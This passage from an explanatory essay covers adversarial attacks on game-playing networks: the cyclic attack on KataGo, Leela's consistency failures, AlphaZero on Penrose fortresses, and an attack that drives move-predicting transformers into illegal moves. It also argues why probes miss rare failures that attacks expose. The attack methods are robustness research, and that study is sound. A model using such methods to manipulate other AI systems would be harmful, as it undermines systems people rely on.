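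These failures are much harder for an opponent to exploit than the one behind the cyclic attack, which the adversary can set up in almost every game. Nobody can rotate the board during a game, and the pawnless positions were random. A bad recommended move can lose a game, but the researchers found such moves by checking hundreds of thousands of positions, and they did not show how to steer Leela into such a position. If Leela faced 40 positions like those in the sample in every game, a change above 0.5 would occur about once in 83 games. Some of those changes would not be blunders, because the position might already have been lost before the move.

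Passing the checks is also weak evidence that an engine evaluates positions correctly, since an engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four. KataGo would probably misjudge a doomed cyclic group and its mirror image in the same way, so the mirror check would miss the error. The recommended-move check would catch it only if KataGo's preferred moves led towards the capture.

Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, though its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's. The version of Stockfish that used its old hand-written formula was more consistent than the neural-network version when the researchers gave it enough extra search to make the two equally strong. This advantage disappeared when both searched the same number of positions, so the extra search probably explains it.

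The Leela results are for a 2023 version. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using a new transformer network, has since outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments. The new version may have lower failure rates.

### Fortresses and Penrose positions

A fortress is a position where a player with far less material can still draw because the opponent cannot break through. The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and it is White's turn.

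```
 8  . . . . . . . .
 7  p . . . . . . .
 6  k p P . . . . .
 5  q r p . b . . .
 4  r p P . . b . .
 3  p P . . . . b .
 2  P . . . K . . .
 1  . . . . . . . .
    a b c d e f g h
```

Black's extra material is worth 29 pawns by the usual piece values. But Black's queen and rooks have no moves, and all three bishops travel on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones. White can keep moving the king between light squares forever, where the bishops can never attack it. Any other move loses, including capturing a rook, which would let Black's other pieces out.

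In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions, including two Penrose positions, variations of both, and fortresses. AlphaZero had to judge the result of each position, where a win was 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Its answer was correct if its estimate after search was within 0.25 of the true value.

In the position above, AlphaZero's value head predicted a win for White, and the search changed this to a loss. The policy head gave the drawing moves and the losing moves about the same probability. This version of AlphaZero had a shortened training run and solved only 3.6% of the set with 1 million visits. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 41% for what seems to be the same training setup and number of visits. A stricter scoring threshold might explain the lower figure.

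The researchers then let AlphaZero start half its training games from the test positions, without telling it the solutions. It learned to judge 96% of the Penrose set correctly. They take this as evidence against Penrose's idea that such puzzles might reveal something in human thinking that no computation can reproduce.

To find out how general this learning was, they trained AlphaZero on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. It solved 88% of the test positions when they were chosen at random, which left variations of the same positions in the training set. When the 17 were the position above and all its variations, it solved 12%. Similarly, after retraining, KataGo handled loops like those it had practised on but remained vulnerable to other kinds.

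#### A team of ten players

Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population might protect Go programs. Zahavy and colleagues had already tried a similar idea in chess, with ten players that share one network. An extra input tells the network which player it is acting for. One player trains in the usual way, and the others receive the reward

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{game}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{diversity}},$$

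where the first part depends on the game's result and λ sets its weight. The second part rewards a player for putting its pieces on different squares from the teammate whose play is most similar. Once the two differ by a set amount, this reward falls to zero, so the players don't have to play badly just to be different. The whole team trained on as many games as a single AlphaZero.

For each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a fixed rule chose one player's answer from the search results. The team and a fully trained AlphaZero both used 100 million visits, and Stockfish 15 had 20 minutes per move:

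| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Team's chosen answer | At least one player right | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 Penrose positions and fortresses | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| 15 puzzles chosen to defeat engines | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |

The improvement on the Penrose set is about two positions. The conventionally trained player alone scored 50.3%, so choosing among ten players did not help there. With ten attempts and only three possible results, at least one player will also sometimes be right by luck. Diversity helped more on the enthusiasts' puzzles, where the team's choice beat its conventional player by nine percentage points.

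#### Fortresses in real games

AlphaZero's error in the Penrose position is as large as KataGo's errors about cyclic groups, but no opponent could force such a position. Black would need three dark-squared bishops, which means promoting at least two pawns to bishops. Ordinary fortresses do occur, as in a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Hazai, where Black was losing, offered the queen, and sealed off the board after White took it.

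People have also used closed positions against engines. Zahavy and colleagues recount how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, the leading engine in 2008, and offered sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard and lost. As in the cyclic attack, he deliberately created a type of position that the program misjudged. But Nakamura is an exceptionally strong player, and such successes became rarer as engines improved. The cyclic attack lets an amateur defeat a program that beats professionals, whereas a fortress usually only saves a draw from a lost position.

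### Making a network play an illegal move

AlphaZero and Leela receive the current board, and their software considers only legal moves. A language model trained on lists of moves has neither aid and must infer the position and the rules from the moves alone. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 such networks to predict the next move and tested them with probes and attacks. They wanted to know whether the networks always choose a legal move. Each network has 86 million parameters, and none is a superhuman player.

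The attacker plays White and may make only legal moves. After the moves *s*, it plays

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal}} M(b \mid s, a),$$

where *M* is the probability that the network gives to the reply *b*. In other words, the attacker tries each legal move, finds the network's most probable illegal reply to it and plays the move for which that probability is highest. The attack succeeds if the network plays an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

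Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 attacks on each network, starting each attack after ten moves from one of that network's training games. The results below are for the networks trained only to predict the next move. During the attacks, each network sampled each part of its move from the four most probable options. The last two columns show how often each network failed against random legal moves and against the attack.

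| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Probe accuracy on occupied squares | Failed against random moves | Failed against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96.3% | 60.1% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random games | 99.1% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random games | 99.9% | 88.1% | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 96.4% | 74.7% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
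| 8 million games with Stockfish as White | 99.8% | 88.6% | 32.6% | 78.7% |
| 16 million human games from Lichess | 99.9% | 91.8% | 24.6% | 65.4% |

More training data made the networks more reliable, but even those with near-perfect results in ordinary games remained vulnerable to attack. The Lichess network chose an illegal move about once in 670 predictions on unseen games. At that rate, it would make at least one illegal move in about 9% of games with 60 replies, but it failed in nearly two thirds of the attacks.

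When the Lichess network always played its most probable move, the attack succeeded about 39% of the time. The success rate rose to 86% when the researchers replaced the familiar opening with 60 random legal moves. They conclude that the network's apparent reliability depends on playing games like those it was trained on.

The success rates somewhat overstate how poorly the networks know the rules, because they include games in which a network wrongly predicted an ending. About half of the attack's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games were of this kind. The Lichess network also failed in 43% of games when it played both sides, slightly more often than under the attack. About 70% of its training games stopped before the rules ended them, mostly because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw, so the network may partly be imitating people who stop early. When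 White played the network's own preferred legal moves, the network wrongly predicted an ending in 21% of games and chose an illegal move in only 3%.

### Whether the decoded board guides the move

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted a linear probe to each network's last layer to predict what is on each square of the board. For the Lichess network, the probe was right on 97% of all squares. Many squares are empty and easy to guess, so the table gives the accuracy on occupied squares, which is lower. If the network chose its moves from the decoded board, errors in that board should lead to illegal moves.

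A second attack tested this by choosing legal moves that maximise the probe's errors. It made the probe less accurate, but the Lichess network failed in only 24.0% of these games, about as often as against random moves. In a version of the test where the network always played its most probable move, only 19% of its illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so errors in that board can't explain the rest.

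The researchers also trained networks to predict the next move and the board together. For the three largest datasets, the accuracy of probes on the last layer rose above 99.9% for occupied squares, but the networks still often broke the rules under attack. The attack's success rate fell only from 65.4% to 61.6% for the Lichess network and rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for the one trained on Stockfish games.

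Finally, Balogh and Jelasity compared how the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the move prediction with how they would have to change to improve the board prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles, which they take as a sign that the tasks use separate parts of the activations. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in 768-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles too.

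Together, the attacks and the joint training make it unlikely that the board decoded from the last layer has much influence on the move. They don't rule it out, because the researchers did not change the decoded board inside the network and check whether the move changed. Earlier layers might also use information about the board before the last layer computes the move. Balogh and Jelasity cite several studies that argue for a causal link between the decoded board and the moves in networks trained on Othello.

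An illegal move is a more elementary mistake than failing to save a cyclic group, and an opponent can provoke it in a real game using only legal moves. But the attacker needs the network's probabilities at every turn, and the study doesn't show that a person could learn the method as Pelrine learned the cyclic attack. A chess program can also easily avoid illegal moves by checking each move against the rules, as AlphaZero and Leela do, whereas no check that simple would stop KataGo from misjudging a cyclic group.

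### Newer attacks on chess engines

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) is the closest recent work to an attack on a leading engine. It includes puzzles, generated with reinforcement learning, that Stockfish often needs a long search to solve. The paper suggests this is because the many pieces on the board create too many lines to examine, but it doesn't show how an opponent could reach these positions during a game. In Go, by contrast, KataGo still chose losing moves in some cyclic positions after a billion visits.

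No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an opponent against a fixed version of Leela or Stockfish, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Chess may offer fewer opportunities for such an attack. Zahavy and colleagues compared six ways of choosing training opponents, some designed for games with rock-paper-scissors patterns, and found none clearly better than the others. They suggest this may be because stronger chess players beat weaker ones fairly consistently. However, Wang and colleagues cited a similar argument about Go, and their adversary was an exception. The six methods were also meant to produce a strong team, not a player that exploits one fixed engine, so they could easily have missed such a weakness.

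## What the probes and the attacks each show about understanding

The chess probes and the attacks on KataGo don't strictly conflict, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. They would contradict each other only if a probe showed that a network computes a concept correctly in the same positions where an attack shows that it gets the concept wrong. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network, which nobody is known to have attacked. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which plays Go, and nobody appears to have probed it for a comparable list of concepts.

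### The argument, program by program

The evidence for the three premises set out at the start (superhuman play, decodable concepts and play that relies on them) comes from different programs:

| Program | Superhuman in ordinary games | Human concepts found in the network | Evidence that it plays by them | Attacks by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | yes | many | correlations | none known |
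| AlphaZero-style Hex agent | not tested against people | most of the nine tested | its moves fit the connecting patterns | none known |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | many | interventions on tactical puzzles | none known |
| Leela Zero (Go) | yes | ladder breakers | intervention on one channel | loses to the cyclic attack |
| KataGo (Go) | yes | survival of groups, from its own ownership output | indirect | loses to the cyclic attack |

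Leela Zero is the only program here with both an intervention and a successful attack. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) reports that the channel that responds to ladder breakers strongly affects the network's choice of move. Pelrine beat the same program by capturing a loop. These results are compatible, because a network can handle ladder breakers well and still misjudge loops. Evidence that a program has one concept is therefore little help in judging whether it has another.

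KataGo is closer to a full counterexample than it may seem. Its ownership output is much like a built-in probe for whether a group survives. This output is presumably accurate in ordinary games, since KataGo trained on millions of them, but it is badly wrong when certain large groups close into a loop. It is uncertain whether KataGo plays by this prediction, because according to Wang and colleagues, the ownership output only speeds up training and plays no part in choosing moves. But the value head, which guides the search, makes the same mistake, so the network probably bases both outputs on the same faulty judgement.

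### Why a probe can miss what an attack finds

Suppose a feature occurs in 0.1% of positions, and the test set has 30,000 positions, as McGrath and colleagues' did for continuous concepts. About 30 of them will have the feature. A yes/no probe that is wrong on all 30 loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so if it is right everywhere else, it scores 99.9%. For a probe that is right about 95% of the time, the standard error of the score is

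$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.13 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the loss would be smaller than the ordinary variation between one test set and another.

These numbers are an illustration, because McGrath and colleagues balanced their yes/no sets so that half the positions had the property. But balancing a Go test set between groups that live and groups that die wouldn't solve the problem, because hardly any groups in either half would be large loops.

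Large loops are probably even rarer than in this example. Wu estimates that they appear in less than 0.1% of games, and a loop is on the board for only part of a game. If it is there for a third of the moves, at most about ten of 30,000 random positions would contain one, and researchers would need at least three million positions to collect 1,000 loops. The adversary produces them in almost every game.

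Average scores for the value head hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues scored KataGo's predictions of the winner with the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the player who won. A 99% prediction has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. If KataGo made such an error in one ordinary game out of 2,000, its average loss would rise by only about 0.002. In the games the adversary won, however, KataGo's loss stayed well above its self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

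A larger random sample would help only if someone thought to examine the loops separately. Probes test concepts that researchers have listed. A list of Go concepts would surely include eyes and liberties, but hardly anyone would have added "large group that connects back to itself" before suspecting a problem. Training the adversary did not require a list because it rewarded any strategy that won.

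An attack may expose only one weakness, because once an adversary has found a winning strategy, training does little to push it toward another. Nearly all the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained captured loops. An adversary's wins also don't reveal their cause. Pelrine had to study the games to discover the strategy, and Wu had to edit positions to connect the error with closed loops. Pelrine couldn't find a consistent strategy in games from early in the adversary's training.

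Both methods are also better at finding a weakness or a concept than at ruling one out. Three of the nine adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' series did poorly against victims that a later adversary beat. A probe can likewise miss information that the network has. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that marks the opponent's queen, on whatever square it stands, when it can be captured. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often and miss the other cases.

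Decoding a concept doesn't explain how the network computes it either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes linear probes as potentially useful clues, but not mechanistic explanations on their own. It adds that any mechanistic explanation is relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. An explanation of how KataGo judges ordinary groups could therefore be correct and still not cover loops.

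### Three readings of KataGo's failure

Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Their main evidence is that each retrained program learned to beat the loops it had practised against, then lost to variations that people find no harder. If the network had a general concept of a loop, its defence should have worked better against those variations.

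But the network can't be completely insensitive to loops, because closing one sharply changes its evaluation. If closing the loop didn't affect its activations, it would evaluate both boards in a minimal pair the same way. It is still plausible that the network reacts to many particular loops without having any feature that covers loops in general.

Alternatively, the network may detect the loop but evaluate it incorrectly. The two channels at layer 26 that separate closed from broken loops are consistent with this, and Sandmann and colleagues' chess puzzles show that a network can encode relevant information and still choose the wrong move. However, the channels may only encode the network's estimate of who is winning, and Wang and colleagues did not test this by intervening on them.

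According to Wu, the network approximates the correct count of liberties or eyes in a way that works on ordinary groups but fails on loops. This fits the minimal pairs and explains why the error usually makes a group look too safe. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu also cites Leela Zero's older trouble with large groups in atari as a sign that networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a general, correct algorithm.

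These readings are partly compatible, because they concern different concepts. A program could judge loops correctly without representing them, as long as it counted every eye once, just as a beginner can point at each eye without noticing the group's shape. KataGo may therefore lack the concept "this group has only one eye", whatever the group's shape, rather than the concept "this group is a loop". If the network counts an eye twice when the loop closes, that miscount would also make its activations differ between closed and broken loops, so the channels at layer 26 could be a by-product of the miscount.

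The substitute reading explains the most with the fewest assumptions, but the evidence for it comes from the network's outputs, and nobody has located the count inside KataGo.

### An experiment to separate the readings

The test for double counting suggested earlier can be extended to separate all three readings. Researchers would fit a probe for eyes on ordinary KataGo positions and apply it, without refitting, to minimal pairs in which a large group with exactly one eye forms either a closed loop or a broken one. They would then replace the activations that encode the eye count in the closed loop with those from the broken loop and see whether KataGo's ownership prediction changes. They could repeat the test with a probe for liberties.

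To avoid the problem with the queen, the probe should use the same weights at every point of the board:

$$\hat{c}_p = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_p + b,$$

where **z**ₚ is the list of activations at point *p*, one from each channel. A probe fitted to groups in one corner would then apply equally to groups in the centre.

A probe of KataGo might also simply recover information the network was given, because its hand-made inputs already mark liberties and safe groups. Researchers could leave the marked groups out of the probe's training and test sets, use Leela Zero, which has no such marks, or train a version of KataGo without them. Wu trained such a version in 2019 to measure how much the extra features helped, and found that they noticeably sped up learning but accounted for only a small part of KataGo's overall improvement.

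Wu recommends testing eyes before liberties, but even the probe for eyes must also be checked on large groups without loops. If it also failed on those, its errors on loops would not be evidence of a problem specific to loops.

The effect of copying the activations can be scored as in the ladder experiment, using the ownership prediction instead of the move probability. An effect of 100% would mean that copying makes KataGo predict the same ownership for the closed loop as for the broken one.

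McGrath and colleagues warn that such interventions can be hard to interpret. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so an experimenter can't change one concept without changing another. Altering the activations directly avoids this, but it may produce combinations that never occur in real positions, and the later layers may then compute nonsense. Minimal pairs reduce both problems, because the two boards are nearly identical and the copied activations come from a real position.

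The readings predict different results if researchers also train a probe to recognise loops and test it on loops of unfamiliar sizes and shapes:

| Reading | Loop probe on unfamiliar loops | Eye probe when the loop closes | Copying the eye count from the broken loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general representation of loops | close to guessing | no consistent change | helps with some shapes at most |
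| Loop registered but misused | accurate | stays at one | little effect, whereas changing the loop signal corrects the prediction |
| Faulty substitute for counting eyes | possibly accurate, because the false count gives the loop away | rises from one to two | corrects the prediction |

The loop probe alone can't distinguish between two of the readings, since it could succeed under either. The eye probe and the intervention are more informative. If the eye probe's output rose to two but copying the count had no effect, the network would be miscounting without relying on the count.

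The double-counting explanation also predicts where the error begins. In the ring of 20 stones with one eye, the two counts meet opposite the eye after ten steps. Information travels at most two points per block, so the false second eye should appear there no earlier than about the fifth block. The stone next to the eye would not receive its own signal back until about the tenth block. If probes showed the error starting opposite the eye and spreading back towards it, that would be strong evidence for double counting, because a bias for or against certain shapes would not be expected to produce this pattern.

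Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Wang and colleagues compared activations but did not probe for eyes, and Wu edited positions but did not examine activations. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* mentions a preliminary attempt by Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh to study how a network responds when a group is in atari, but reports no findings from it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

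*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* calls KataGo's failure "a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis". The hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, holds roughly that some concepts fit the world so well that very different learners will converge on them. If it is true, advanced AI systems may share many human concepts, which would make it easier to understand these systems and tell them what people want.

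Go should be a favourable case because it has simple rules and few basic concepts, which is partly why Du chose to study it. A chess network might get far by learning what each piece is worth on each square, whereas a Go network needs a concept of liberties that works for groups of any size and shape, anywhere on the board.

The post's author distinguishes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it may have so many such errors that a new adversary can always find another. The author considers the second much more worrying. Tseng and colleagues' later results fall between the two. New adversaries kept winning, but most of the reliable attacks were versions of the same cyclic attack, so the known errors form one large family with at least one exception, the gift attack.

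One commenter on the post argued that the failure counts heavily against a strict version of the hypothesis, which holds that every learner converges on a natural concept rather than a slightly different one. KataGo seems to have learned a slightly different concept of liberties, which agrees with the real one in nearly every game.

Wu replied that there are two simple ways to count liberties, and that ordinary games hardly ever distinguish them. Small differences in how easily a network learns each one can then determine which one it learns. This suggests a weaker hypothesis, that learners converge when their experience clearly favours one concept over the alternatives. It is easier to defend but less reassuring, because people may not know which alternatives the training data did not rule out.

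Another commenter thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and expected that training for robustness would bring it closer. Retraining did improve how the network handled some loops, but not all of them.

One reply even took the attack as support for the hypothesis, because the adversary found a plan that players can describe in terms of live groups and capturing races, and Pelrine could carry it out. The adversary could instead have won through a series of odd moves that no person could make sense of. But the fact that people can describe the adversary's strategy in their own concepts doesn't show that the adversary has those concepts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges loops too, which may be one reason it occasionally lets a trapped group escape.

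Go provides some evidence for convergence. In the comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes a small network trained only to predict human players' moves. Its activations included a pattern that Go players would recognise as territory, although it had never learned to predict the score or the winner. But the network learned from human games, so it is a weaker example of convergence than AlphaZero.

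Wu found the same error with loops in independently trained Go programs, so networks trained separately can converge on the same mistake. Hammersborg and Strümke's finding that Leela resembles AlphaZero shows that a result in chess is not peculiar to one network, but both networks could still have learned the same substitute for a human concept, one that fails in the same rare positions.

### What it takes to have a concept

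The philosopher Saul Kripke discussed a similar problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, all their past answers fit both functions, so we can't tell from them whether the person meant "plus" or "quus". Similarly, nearly all of KataGo's ordinary games fit both a correct method of counting and one that fails on large loops.

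Researchers can give KataGo new positions and find out which function its network computes. This doesn't solve Kripke's problem, because people who have the concept of addition also make systematic mistakes when they add. One could describe KataGo as applying the right concept badly, or as correctly applying a different one. The experiment with the probes could show how the network arrives at its answer, but not which description to prefer.

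How a learner responds to correction can help show whether it misapplied a concept or had a different one. Someone who has counted an eye twice will usually accept the correction and apply it to other groups. After retraining on loops, KataGo improved on many of them but still failed on others that an amateur would find just as easy. It is therefore more natural to say that KataGo had a different concept and that retraining added exceptions to it.

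The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed another condition in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the generality constraint, which requires concepts to combine freely. A person who can think that one thing is red and another is round must also be able to think that the first is round. KataGo can judge whether large groups and small loops are safe, but it becomes unreliable when a group is both large and a loop. This doesn't strictly violate the constraint, because KataGo still produces a judgement about every loop, and the constraint concerns what someone is able to think, not whether their judgement is correct. A useful test of robust understanding therefore has to require accuracy across such combinations as well.

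One could object that people would fail this test too. Two-headed dragons confuse many players at first, and some capturing races are difficult even for professionals, so a blind spot doesn't always show a lack of understanding.

Tseng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining human-robustness relative to people of a chosen skill, whether amateurs, professionals or world champions. The definition covers a specified range of opponents, since no program could withstand every imaginable one. If amateurs also misjudged a certain two-headed dragon, KataGo's failure on it would not count under the amateur standard. But amateurs can stop the attacks that Tseng and colleagues examined, so the programs fail even that standard.

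The comparison might be less one-sided in other fields. Image classifiers often fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Tseng and colleagues say people are probably much less sensitive to such changes, but that researchers are still studying the question.

KataGo can search before it moves, much as a human player can stop and count, so a fair comparison between them should take search into account. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more, and comparing this with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By this measure, KataGo does fairly well against the gift attack but poorly against the strongest cyclic attacks. Extra search therefore corrects some of its mistakes, but often not the one that cyclic attacks exploit, which a person could correct by counting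 a group's eyes one at a time.
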